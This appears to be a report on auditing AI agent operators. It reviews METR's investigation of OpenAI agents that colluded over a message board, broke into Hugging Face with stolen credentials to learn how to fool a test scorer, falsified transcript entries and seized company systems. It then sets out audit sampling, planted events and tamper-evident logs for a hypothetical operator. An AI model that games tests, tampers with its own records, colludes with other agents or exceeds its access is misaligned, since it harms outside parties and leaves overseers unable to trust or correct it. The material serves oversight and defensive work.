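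According to METR, OpenAI selected transcripts for the last visit by a simple rule: they had to be ExploitGym transcripts from either of two models, dated 7 to 13 July, that mentioned the message board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped, the total was about 1,300. A rule like this leaves an operator much less room to pick transcripts than a search for whatever its staff consider relevant.

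METR's timeline of the investigation makes it possible to compare what it knew after each visit.

| Visit | Evidence | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 selected transcripts; the full message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time for the message board | A better picture of the agents' reasoning and of the kinds of messages they sent, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated their cooperation was |
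| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Large joint projects to fool the test's scoring program, a detailed order of events, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts |

Some of the investigators' early interpretations were wrong. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

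The falsified entries matter most here because they affect how far anyone can trust the transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, METR would have described the agents' behaviour without knowing that some of them had tampered with the record of it. The investigators needed both more transcripts and more time to find the tampering. An earlier scan for deception had missed it, and they found it when they followed up that scan and then ran a new one aimed at tampering.

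### Tracing 100 messages

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their completeness check with a new random sample of 100 messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July. An AI analyst searched the transcripts for the exact action that had written each message. It found the action for 93. For six more, it found only the agent or a script that the agent had started. It could not trace the remaining message.

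Since 99 of the 100 sampled messages came from agents in the dataset, METR believes that those agents produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, though a sample of 100 cannot rule out a figure nearer 95%. Resets and early endings left gaps in many of their transcripts, so METR estimates that it could read a bit over 90% of the activity. A separate calculation, based on how long the resets lasted, suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board, which is consistent with that estimate.

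The check is useful because the message board and the transcripts are different records of the same events, so withholding a transcript would have left messages on the board with no matching transcript. But both records came from OpenAI, and the sample would not have revealed a gap if someone had removed an agent's messages along with its transcript. METR worked directly with only the 1.2 million entries that carried the agents' usual message prefix. It examined the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher, who helped confirm that they did not look like deliberate communication.

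The percentages also describe only activity on one message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but the dataset was built to cover only those that used the board, so an agent that cheated alone or communicated only by another route could be missing from both the sample and the transcripts. METR found some communication elsewhere, including through files on outside services, but its scans suggested that this was a small minority.

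The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example by asking the computer for the date. When METR hid a known time and tried to predict it from the others, the typical error was about 12 seconds, although the worst was around nine hours. It then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and its estimates were correct to within a few minutes. The main events were hours apart, so their order is fairly certain.

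### Falsified transcripts and an analyst from the same family

The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check whether they had reached the answer honestly, so some worked out how to falsify a transcript. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, and expects the real number to be somewhat higher because its scan missed at least one known case. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering.

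Every falsified entry that METR found was a small test and easy to recognise. In one, an agent ran a command that should have returned the word "REAL", and the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST" instead. The agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, and showed no interest in falsifying that reasoning. More skilful tampering might have gone undetected. METR thinks this unlikely, because it would expect to have seen some attempts of middling quality between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. The argument is good, but it assumes that the agents improved gradually and that the scans would have caught the intermediate attempts.

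The investigators found no case of an agent rewriting earlier entries in the real transcripts up to 13 July, but they cannot rule it out for the following week, when agents took over more of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator control of the store that held it. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the board significantly, because they had little reason to and the attempts it saw to delete messages failed. But METR had no transcripts from the days when deletion would have been easiest.

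The investigators could not read the 1,300 transcripts themselves, as many were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the team could check. METR ran twelve scans of the full dataset for particular kinds of behaviour but did not have time to read much of the final analysis from three of them, including the one on evading security checks.

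The analysts made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR also noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

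METR did not catch Sol lying, but it says it might not have noticed if Sol had. Hugging Face's investigation shows at least one other way to do the work. Commercial models refused to process its attack logs, so its staff ran another developer's open model on their own machines. OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a rival's model read its agents' raw reasoning, but running an open model inside OpenAI would have kept that reasoning in the company. A second opinion on even a random sample of the transcripts would have given some idea of how lenient Sol was.

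### The critics' case

Critics of the investigation mostly praise the investigators but object to the conditions they worked under. They find it hard to justify a review window that excludes the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, arguably the more alarming event. They also argue that the cause predates the window, and OpenAI's technical report supports this. The internal research model had trained when agents could already use an unintended message board and reach the internet, so it may have learned some of the behaviour then. METR read almost nothing from that period.

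One critic concluded that METR should have withdrawn publicly once it realised this. METR answers that root causes were outside the agreed scope, a limit it states plainly. Withdrawing would also have left the public with only OpenAI's account, which was less detailed in some respects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents and the examples of their messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference. METR published many of the agents' messages and described the instructions, which told the agents to use only the specified weakness.

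METR also reached a different view of the motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents expected Hugging Face to hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required code for any task within hours of finding one another, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. The two accounts overlap, but METR's added a more serious warning that outsiders would have missed if they had only repeated OpenAI's view, because breaking into another company to deceive a checker is more worrying than doing so to copy answers.

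A second criticism is that the investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI controls redactions and future access. METR concedes part of this. It writes that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims. Few assessors make this useful admission, but readers cannot see which passages were affected. Wording and emphasis seem more exposed than counts, so METR's figures deserve more weight than its descriptions, including its praise for OpenAI's openness.

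The investigation was partly independent. Collection was not, since OpenAI captured and supplied everything except what Hugging Face had published. Access was partly independent by the end, when a simple rule had replaced OpenAI's own selection. METR formed its own judgement, under pressure that it disclosed, and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI.

The critics' objection about the missing experiments is well founded. Without access to the main model, the investigators could not test whether the agents would still cheat if the task changed slightly, or whether they would have done something worse. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just broken into another company. But it kept the model in restricted storage, so a later investigation could still run those experiments under tight controls if OpenAI allowed it.

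Critics also point out that using a model from the incident to analyse the incident would fail badly if such models were really covering for one another. METR accepts that its method offers no protection against this. The danger is greatest when the analysis finds little or no sign of a behaviour. A person can check Sol's finding that an agent attacked Hugging Face by opening the transcript, but no particular transcript could confirm its finding that there were almost no attempts to deceive people.

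METR's evidence therefore supports some conclusions much better than others.

| Conclusion | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Strong | Hugging Face's own records agree with OpenAI's |
| Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board | Strong | METR traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in its dataset |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Fairly strong | The dataset is nearly complete, but Sol decided which agents counted |
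| The main motive was to learn how to fool the scoring program | Fairly strong | Many agents wrote this in their reasoning, though Sol picked out most of the passages that people read |
| Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts | Strong as a minimum | The known cases were obvious, and subtler ones could have escaped |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Weak | It depends on Sol finding little, and Sol tended to be lenient |
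| The attack was an isolated event | None | The question was out of scope, and OpenAI describes related behaviour from May onwards |
| A particular part of the training caused the behaviour | None | METR had neither the training data nor the main model |
| OpenAI's safeguards and repairs are adequate | None | METR did not examine them |

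## Testing whether the operator's data are complete and accurate

Most assessors of AI systems will work from data that the operator supplies, as METR did at OpenAI. Financial auditors are used to this problem, because they judge a company largely from its own books. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, auditors who rely on information from the company must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. *AS 1105* also treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and states that more evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. Auditors sometimes neglect these tests, and PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports*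 (2024) lists the testing of company data among the common areas of deficiency in its 2021 and 2022 inspections.

Suppose the hospital will renew its contract only if an outside assessor checks Calder's records for October to December, and Calder agrees to keep every full transcript until the check is over. The assessor could proceed as follows:

1. Get a written description of all the activity the verdict will cover, including every exclusion.
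2. Have Calder fix the dataset before it learns what the assessor will sample.
3. Draw the sample without Calder's help.
4. Compare the records with a source that Calder does not control.
5. Plant events whose details Calder's staff do not know.
6. Re-run a sample of Calder's tests and analyses.
7. Write down what nobody could check.

Planting events has to start in October, because they must pass through Calder's systems along with the real work. An assessor with little time should spend most of it on outside sources and planted events, because the other steps are unlikely to reveal activity that Calder never recorded.

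### Describing the population and fixing the data

In auditing, the "population" is the full set of data that an auditor samples from and wants to draw conclusions about, a definition cited by the FRC, the British audit regulator. An assessor of AI systems can easily sample from one set and draw conclusions about a larger one, for example by sampling stored transcripts and then giving a verdict on everything the agents did.

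Calder's description should therefore name every system that ran agents, including pilots, internal tests and subagents. It should also give the model versions, the dates, any periods when logging was off, and the rules for deleting records. Calder should then account for every session. Suppose its agents started 10,000 sessions and it holds 9,400 transcripts. It deleted 350 at customers' request, and 180 sessions crashed before saving anything. The remaining 70 sessions are only 0.7% of the total, but if agents did something harmful in 50 sessions, all 50 could be among them. The assessor should ask for those 70 sessions by their identifiers.

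Calder then locks the dataset before the sample is drawn, either by handing over a full copy or by giving the assessor a fingerprint of each transcript. A random sample of 300 from the 9,400 transcripts would contain only one or two of 50 harmful sessions on average. If Calder knew the sample in advance, it would have to alter only those one or two, but if it has to lock the data first, it must tamper with all 50 to be sure of hiding the harm from the assessor. If a customer later insists on deletion, Calder can delete the transcript but should leave its identifier on the list, with the date and the reason.

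### Drawing the sample

Under AS 1105, auditors may pick out suspicious or unusual items, but they cannot project the results onto the whole population. The first transcripts that OpenAI gave METR were a selection of this kind. Every item must have a chance of selection for the result to apply to the population, as the Australian standard-setter AUASB also requires. Calder's assessor could number the fixed list and use a program to select items at random. The program's starting value should be one that nobody could have known when Calder fixed the list, such as the winning numbers of a lottery drawn the next day.

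The assessor must also choose which list to sample from. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, points out that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor looking for sales that a company left out of its books can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment has a matching recorded sale. METR likewise started from 100 messages and traced them back to transcripts. Calder's assessor could take file deletions from the customers' storage logs and look for a matching transcript for each. This comparison also tests accuracy, since the time, file and account in the transcript should match those in the customer's log.

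Even if the assessor samples 100 deletions and finds a transcript for every one, other transcripts may be missing. If 3% were missing, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the assessor can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% are missing. For a sample of n with none missing, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a simpler version, 3/n, for samples of more than 30. A sample of 300 with none missing therefore gives a bound of 1%. If one transcript in a sample of 100 is missing, the bound rises from about 3% to about 4.7%.

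The bound covers only the kind of item the assessor sampled, so a hundred matched deletions are no evidence about emails the agents sent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no adverse events.

Random sampling is also poor at finding a few records that somebody removed on purpose. If an outside list covers a million sessions and Calder has removed the transcripts of ten, a random sample of 300 has about a 0.3% chance of including any of the ten. The assessor would need to sample about 259,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one.

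If both lists are machine-readable, a program can compare all million entries to check whether each transcript exists. AS 1105 lists effective automation as one reason to examine a whole population. Sampling is necessary only for work that takes human time, such as reading the transcripts. Even then, under AS 2315, auditors should individually examine any items for which they cannot accept the risk of sampling. For the hospital, these would include every session that touched its backups.

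Sometimes the operator cannot produce a record that should exist. Suppose the assessor draws 300 of the 9,400 transcripts that Calder says it holds, and Calder can't find six. That 2% gap suggests that about 190 are missing overall, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 400. Under AS 2315, an auditor asks whether the conclusion would change if the missing items were all bad. Here it would, because six harmful sessions in 300 is a far higher rate than Calder has ever reported. The assessor therefore has to find other evidence about the six, perhaps from the customers concerned. If all six were on a server that failed in November, the loss was probably an accident, but if they come from different servers and all involve deleted backups, the assessor should doubt the rest of what Calder has supplied.

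### Asking outsiders directly

A company that claims to have $10 million in the bank could forge a bank statement, so auditors get the figure from the bank. PCAOB's *AS 2310* sets out the procedure, called confirmation. The auditor chooses the accounts, sends the request directly to the bank and receives the reply directly from it. If the reply goes to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the bank to send it again. Instead of sending a request, the auditor may look up the balance on the bank's secure website. The auditor should not use an outside service to carry the messages if the company can override that service's controls.

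Even experienced auditors get this wrong. When the PCAOB rewrote the standard, it cited continued inspection findings and enforcement cases, including auditors' failures to keep control of the process (Federal Register, 2023).

Calder's assessor can copy much of this procedure. It should choose which customers to contact and write to them from its own address, without going through Calder's account managers. AS 2310 notes that a blank form, on which the bank fills in the balance, may give more reliable evidence than one that states the balance and asks the bank to confirm it. So the assessor should ask the hospital to list any files it lost between October and December, without first telling it that Calder knows of none. A letter that asks customers to reply only if they disagree would give much weaker evidence, because customers who don't reply may not have opened it.

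If 30 of 50 customers reply and none reports a problem, the assessor still knows nothing about the other 20. It should follow up with those 20 and then look for other evidence. It should also consider whether any customer has a reason to protect Calder, such as a discount or a confidential settlement.

Confirmation works better for banks than it will for AI, because a bank's records normally establish the balance. The hospital may honestly reply that nothing happened, unaware that its only backup is gone. The assessor should therefore ask customers to check something specific, such as whether every backup on their October list still exists. Several other outside sources can help, though none covers everything.

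| Source | What the assessor can learn from it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, or the supplier of the AI model | How many machines ran and for how long, how many requests went to the model, which stored files disappeared | Little about why the agents acted; no cloud records exist if the operator owns its machines |
| Network provider | When the agents contacted outside addresses and how much data they sent | Encryption usually hides the content |
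| Customers | Damage to their files, entries in their own access logs | They may not notice quiet damage |
| Affected third parties | Break-ins or unwanted traffic on their systems | They may not know whose agents were responsible, and the assessor may not know whom to ask |
| Staff | Incidents that left no record, periods when logging failed | They may fear for their jobs or misremember |

Suppose the cloud provider billed Calder for 52,000 hours of computing on the servers that run its agents, but the transcripts account for only 46,000. The other 6,000 hours may be idle time or software tests, but Calder should be able to show which. If it can't, the assessor has found possible agent activity without a transcript, even though nobody outside Calder knows what the agents were doing.

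Calder might offer to forward the cloud provider's bill. Auditors face the same situation when a company passes on electronic information that it received from someone else. Under an amendment to AS 1105, they must find out how the company received and handled the information, then test either whether the company changed it or the controls over its handling. The amendment applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). Calder's assessor can avoid most of this work by asking Calder to authorise the provider to send the bill directly.

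Staff need a reporting channel that Calder's managers cannot read. An engineer who remembers that logging was off for a weekend can point the assessor to an undocumented gap. The assessor should follow such leads but not rely on interviews alone. Under AS 1105, inquiry of a company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works.

### Estimating what both lists missed

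Two incomplete lists of incidents can give an estimate of how many incidents are on neither. Suppose Calder's own list for the past two years has 80 incidents. The assessor compiles a second list from customers, with 50 incidents, and 40 of them are also on Calder's list. Calder therefore knew about 80% of the incidents that customers reported. If it found the same share of all incidents, its 80 are 80% of the total:

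total = (Calder's list × customers' list) ÷ incidents on both = 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

Together, the lists contain 90 different incidents, so about ten of the estimated 100 are on neither. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal numbers from repeated catches. The estimate is rough because there are only 50 customer reports. The 95% interval for Calder's share is about 67% to 89%, which puts the total between 90 and 120 incidents.

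In *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (2021), Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues applied the method to a similar pair of lists. Swedish employers must report work injuries to a national register, and many employees can also report them directly to an insurance company. For 2013, the register had 70,063 injuries and the insurer had 44,075, with 31,189 on both lists. The simple formula gives a total of about 99,000 injuries, of which the register held about 71%. By the same formula, about 16,000 injuries were on neither list, although Kreshpaj and colleagues report a lower mean estimate of 13,522.

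The share of injuries on neither list was about 18% for those that did not lead to hospital or specialist care, but 3% for those that put the worker in hospital. Calder's assessor should likewise make separate estimates for serious and minor incidents if there are enough of each, because the assessor could learn little about the serious ones from a single figure for all incidents.

The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. This is often false, because the same things make an incident hard for everyone to notice. Suppose 100 incidents caused visible trouble, and the lists of 80 and 50 came entirely from those. In another 60 incidents, scripts deleted files that nobody needed at the time, so neither Calder nor its customers noticed. The true total is 160, and Calder's list holds only half of them. The assessor would still have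 lists of 80 and 50 with 40 in common, and so would calculate a total of 100.

The estimate is also too low if some incidents reached one list only through the other. Suppose customers learned of 20 of the shared incidents only because Calder told them. Without those 20, customers would have listed 30 incidents, 20 of them also on Calder's list, and the estimate would be 80 × 30 ÷ 20 = 120. Telling customers would therefore have made Calder's records look more complete than they were. *Recapture or Precapture* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls such cases "precaptured" because someone passed them from one source to another. The assessor should therefore ask how each incident got onto each list.

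Adding a third list can help detect such links, but it doesn't always determine the total. Jones and colleagues examined treatment, arrest and probation lists containing 192,551 people in England with serious drug problems. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Choosing between them required knowledge of how the services referred people to one another.

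Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. If Calder and its customers describe the same incident differently and the assessor recognises only 32 of the 40 matches, the estimate rises to 125. The Swedish researchers treated two reports about the same worker as one injury if their dates were within a week of each other. An assessor needs a similar rule and should set it before seeing the result.

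The method can work well when events are clear and hard to overlook. In a Norwegian study of deaths at work, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, estimates from two registers agreed with the number of cases that researchers found in four registers. AI incidents are much easier to miss than deaths. If the matching is sound, the assessor should usually treat the estimated total as a minimum, and 80% as the largest share of incidents that Calder's list is likely to include.

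### Planting events

An assessor who plants an event already knows what happened and only has to check whether Calder recorded it. The assessor could open an account with Calder as an ordinary customer and fill the database with invented patients, so that no real person loses anything. The assessor would then arrange for an agent to delete certain files and keep a private list of the file names and times.

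If 54 of 60 planted events appear in the records, Calder's capture rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 95%. The assessor should also look at the six missing events. If they were the only ones planted inside scripts, Calder is not recording the kind of event that made the hospital lose its backup, and the overall 90% is misleading.

The assessor can also follow planted events through to the operator's final incident count. In the earlier example, Calder reported only 9 of 50 harmful sessions because it lost some at every step. If the assessor had planted 60 such events that quarter, about 11 of them, or 18%, would have reached the final count. Dividing the 9 real incidents by that share gives about 49, close to the true 50. The assessor could make this estimate without knowing how many sessions Calder lost at each step. The interval is wide, from about 30 to 94, but the hospital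 would know that 9 was much too low.

This works only if Calder treats planted events like real ones. Suppose its staff recognise 30 of the 60 and make sure all 30 are recorded, while the systems capture 24 of the other 30. The assessor again counts 54 out of 60, but the true capture rate is 80%. The AI system may also recognise planted events and behave differently. Auditors have a similar problem when they watch a company's staff at work, and AS 1105 warns that being observed may change how people do the job.

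An assessor can make the events harder to recognise by using long-standing customers' accounts, with their consent, and spreading the events over the quarter. A new account with tidy invented data and no other activity is easy to spot. Somebody at Calder has to authorise the exercise, for legal reasons and so that a false alarm doesn't escalate. That person should have no part in monitoring and should not know the dates.

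The assessor can use real incidents to check whether the disguise worked. In the earlier example, customers reported 50 incidents, and Calder had recorded 40 of them, or 80%. Calder recorded 90% of the planted events, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. If Calder had recorded only 20 of the 50, the assessor should suspect either that Calder recognised the planted events or that they were easier to capture than real ones.

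### Re-running a sample

AS 1105 uses "reperformance" to mean that an auditor independently repeats work the company's staff did. The simplest way to apply this to an AI system is to recalculate the operator's figures. If Calder reports that its monitor flagged 24 sessions, the assessor can run the same version of the monitor, with the same threshold, on the fixed dataset. Some monitors give slightly different answers each time, but a result of 40 would need an explanation. For example, Calder may have changed the threshold halfway through the quarter or left out a group of customers.

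Repeating the agents' work is harder than repeating a chimney reading in Gujarat, because no session runs exactly the same way twice. The assessor can still test a reported rate. Suppose Calder says that its agents exceed their permissions in 2% of test tasks, and the assessor repeats 200 of the tasks. If the true rate is 2%, the assessor would find four violations on average. Six or more would occur by chance about one time in five, so six is no reason for suspicion. Ten or more would occur less than 1% of the time, and the assessor should then ask whether Calder used a different model or different settings, or reported only its best run.

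A successful re-run shows that the operator's result is repeatable, but not that the test was good. An agent that recognised the test the first time will probably recognise it again.

### Recording what nobody could check

An operator may refuse some of these tests, and others may be too expensive or impossible. The assessor should list each gap beside the conclusion it affects, with the reason for it. For example, OpenAI estimated that the main message board held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through its package store. Wijk and colleagues, the METR investigators at OpenAI, reported the figure as OpenAI's and said that it agreed with their own understanding. They added that they had not investigated it carefully, so readers can tell that they are mostly relying on OpenAI for it.

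Calder may refuse to share a customer's data because a contract forbids it, so a refusal doesn't prove that something is wrong. But the assessor shouldn't assume that the sessions it couldn't check were harmless. If finding harm in those sessions would change the verdict, the assessor should limit the verdict to the sessions it could check.

The table uses the figures from the examples above.

| Test result | What the assessor may conclude | What to ask for next |
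|---|---|---|
| The operator's session counts add up, and every exclusion has a reason | The description is consistent, though it may still leave out whole systems | An outside count, such as the cloud provider's bill |
| 70 of 10,000 sessions have no explanation | Those 70 could contain every serious incident | Their identifiers, and outside evidence of what happened in them |
| None of 100 items from an outside list is missing | At most about 3% of such items are missing (1% for a sample of 300) | An automated comparison of the whole list, and a full check of high-risk sessions |
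| The operator can't produce 6 of 300 sampled transcripts | About 2% are missing, and the loss may not be random | The cause, and other evidence about those six sessions |
| Most customers confirm that they lost nothing | Visible damage to those customers is unlikely | Answers from the customers who did not reply, and a check of specific files |
| A customer reports an incident that is not on the operator's list | The list is incomplete | The point at which the incident dropped out, and a search for similar cases |
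| Two lists suggest that the operator holds 80% of incidents | The true share is probably 80% or less | A third source, and an account of how each incident reached each list |
| 54 of 60 planted events appear in the records | The operator captures about 80% to 95% of events like these, if nobody recognised them | Details of the six that are missing, and whether the other 54 reached the incident count |
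| The operator captures planted events far more often than real ones | Somebody may have recognised the planted events, or they were too easy | New events that look more like ordinary work |
| A re-run gives 10 violations in 200 tasks when the operator reported 2% | Chance is an unlikely explanation | The model version, the settings and the results of every earlier run |
| The operator refuses a test | Nothing about the matter that the test would have covered | The reason in writing, an alternative test, and a narrower verdict if there is none |

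## Collecting records that the operator cannot quietly change

An assessor who arrives in January can test the records that Calder kept from October to December. But no test will recover an action that nobody recorded, and the assessor may never learn that somebody rewrote a transcript in November. Calder, the hospital and the assessor can make both problems less likely by agreeing before the quarter starts on how to collect the records. The system could work as follows:

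1. A recorder sits between Calder's agents and the customers' databases, on a machine where the agents have no account. It makes a record of each command that passes and each file that changes.
2. The recorder signs each record as it makes it.
3. It combines all the records into a hash tree, which reduces the whole log to one short code, the root.
4. Every minute, it sends the latest root to an outside witness, such as a university or the hospital itself.
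5. After the quarter ends, the assessor chooses which records to see.
6. Calder hands over each chosen record with a proof that it was in the log. It also proves that the log only grew between one root and the next.

Calder still stores the records. The witness holds only the roots, which reveal nothing about the hospital's patients.

### A recorder that the agents cannot reach

OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts in 2026, so an agent should not be able to write to the record of its own run. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends a monitor that collects tool calls, network activity and other observations through a one-way channel. The monitor does not question the agent or store its findings where the agent could read them, because an agent that notices the monitoring may change its behaviour. Lu applies the same rule to AI systems that help with an evaluation, so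 Calder's AI monitor could read the records but not edit them.

The signing key needs the same protection. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If Calder's agents could read the recorder's key, as OpenAI's agents could read some of its security credentials, they could sign false records. Calder's administrators can probably access the key too, so a signature alone protects the records from the agents but not from Calder.

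A recorder's position determines what it can record. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for groups of agents, places recorders at five points that an agent cannot avoid when it acts: calls to the model, tool calls, messages to other agents, writes to memory and delegation of work. Even a recorder of tool calls may show only that a script ran, which is how Calder missed the deleted backup. To catch that deletion, the recorder has to be at the storage system, which receives each deletion as a separate request whether or not a script issued it.

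In *HANSARD*, each recorder also numbers its entries. If somebody removes entry 5,017, the jump from 5,016 to 5,018 shows that an entry is missing. Numbering can't be used to detect activity on a channel that has no recorder.

### How a hash tree works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function, for example, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint of the file.

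Calder could hash its entire log as one file and give the hash to a witness. Any later change would then be detectable, but checking a single record would require the whole log, including every other customer's data. With a hash tree, someone can check one record without seeing the rest of the log.

For a log of eight records, the recorder hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this step to get two hashes, then one, called the root. To prove that record 3 was in the log, Calder gives the assessor the record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The assessor hashes record 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the root that the witness holds. If Calder has changed even one character of record 3, the final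 hash will not match the root.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 records (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Calder's 10,000 sessions would fill such a log if each contained about 105 actions, and the proofs for a sample of 300 records would total less than 200 kilobytes. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for agents on personal computers, cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

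The proof that the log only grew works in a similar way. Suppose the witness received a root when the log held four records and another when it held eight. The second root is the hash of the first root joined with the joint hash of records 5 to 8. Calder supplies that joint hash, and the witness repeats the calculation to check that the result matches the second root. If Calder had changed or removed any of the first four records in between, it could not find a hash that produced a match.

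### What the outside witness adds

Without a witness, Calder could change a record, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original, and every proof would still pass. A witness that holds the old root can expose this without understanding the records or even seeing them. If the recorder sends the witness a root every minute, a quarter's roots take up about four megabytes.

The interval between roots matters because Calder can still rewrite anything it has recorded since the last one. With one root a day, an administrator who learns at ten in the morning that a backup was deleted may have until midnight to alter the record. A root every minute would leave the administrator hardly any time to notice the deletion before the next root.

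A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show the hospital the root of one and the assessor the root of the other. Each version would pass every test. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a log for agent sessions, the designers of the logs for web certificates recognised this danger but left the remedy for later. *NovaFabric* adopts Syta and colleagues' solution, in which several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it. Calder would then have to persuade every witness to sign both versions.

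The witness cannot restore a record that Calder has lost. If Calder fails to produce record 5,017, the roots show that Calder once had it but not what it contained. The agreement therefore also needs a retention rule or a requirement that someone else store an encrypted copy.

### The precedent of web certificates

Hash trees with outside checking already work on a very large scale. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate of its identity issued by a company called a certification authority. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, an impostor can pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs, which makes wrongly issued ones easier to discover. It now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History*.

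*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013) describes how outsiders can check the logs. A log's operator issues a signed timestamp for a certificate, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't provide that proof, the timestamp is evidence that the log did not work correctly. Anyone can also search the logs for suspicious certificates.

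The last part is hard to copy for AI because Calder's log contains private data, so the public can't search it. But Calder could let each customer see the entries about its own files. The hospital could then check every deletion in its storage system against Calder's log, without waiting for an assessor to draw a sample.

### Events that never reach the log

A log cannot be used to check events that were never sent to it. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* with a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. In one month the agent sends two approved external emails and logs both, and in another it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The log, the signatures and the roots that a witness holds are the same in both months, so checking the log alone cannot show that the firm's claim is true.

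Designers of such systems don't always make clear that the records may be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. *Mandato* (2026), which proposes checking agents' actions against signed permissions, claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That claim can hold at best only for actions that pass through the system.

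The remedy is a second record that someone else writes. In Zhao's example, every external email has to pass through a mail gateway. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four. Zhao does not conclude that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have sent it from the same account. To help settle such cases, Zhao suggests that the gateway also record which program sent each message.

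Zhao treats the gateway as independent because a different team runs it. But the same company employs both teams, so this separation should not satisfy an outsider, though it may satisfy the firm's own managers. For the hospital, a second record is independent only if it is outside Calder's trust domain.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, measured how much a second record helps. They studied harnesses, the programs that run agents and usually write the records too. They made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in half of them and invented a sentence in the other half. The record used a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. The chain passed verification every time, because the harness had falsified the entries before computing their hashes. A separate ledger, which recorded the messages between harness and model,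 every process started and every file changed, exposed all 28 falsifications.

The researchers then altered one item in each of 66 records from later runs. They had fixed the rules for comparing record and ledger before those runs. The comparison found 64 of the alterations. In the 84 unaltered records, it never falsely reported an addition, although it did find real gaps in 15. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is less certain. It flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the rules named beforehand, and one after the researchers added exemptions, some of which they wrote after reading the records.

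Careful reading was an unreliable way to find altered records. An AI reader given only the records identified 49% of the altered ones and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered ones. Another identified 85%, but only by suspecting 42% of the unaltered ones. People did worse than the AI readers, identifying 37% by majority vote among three readers.

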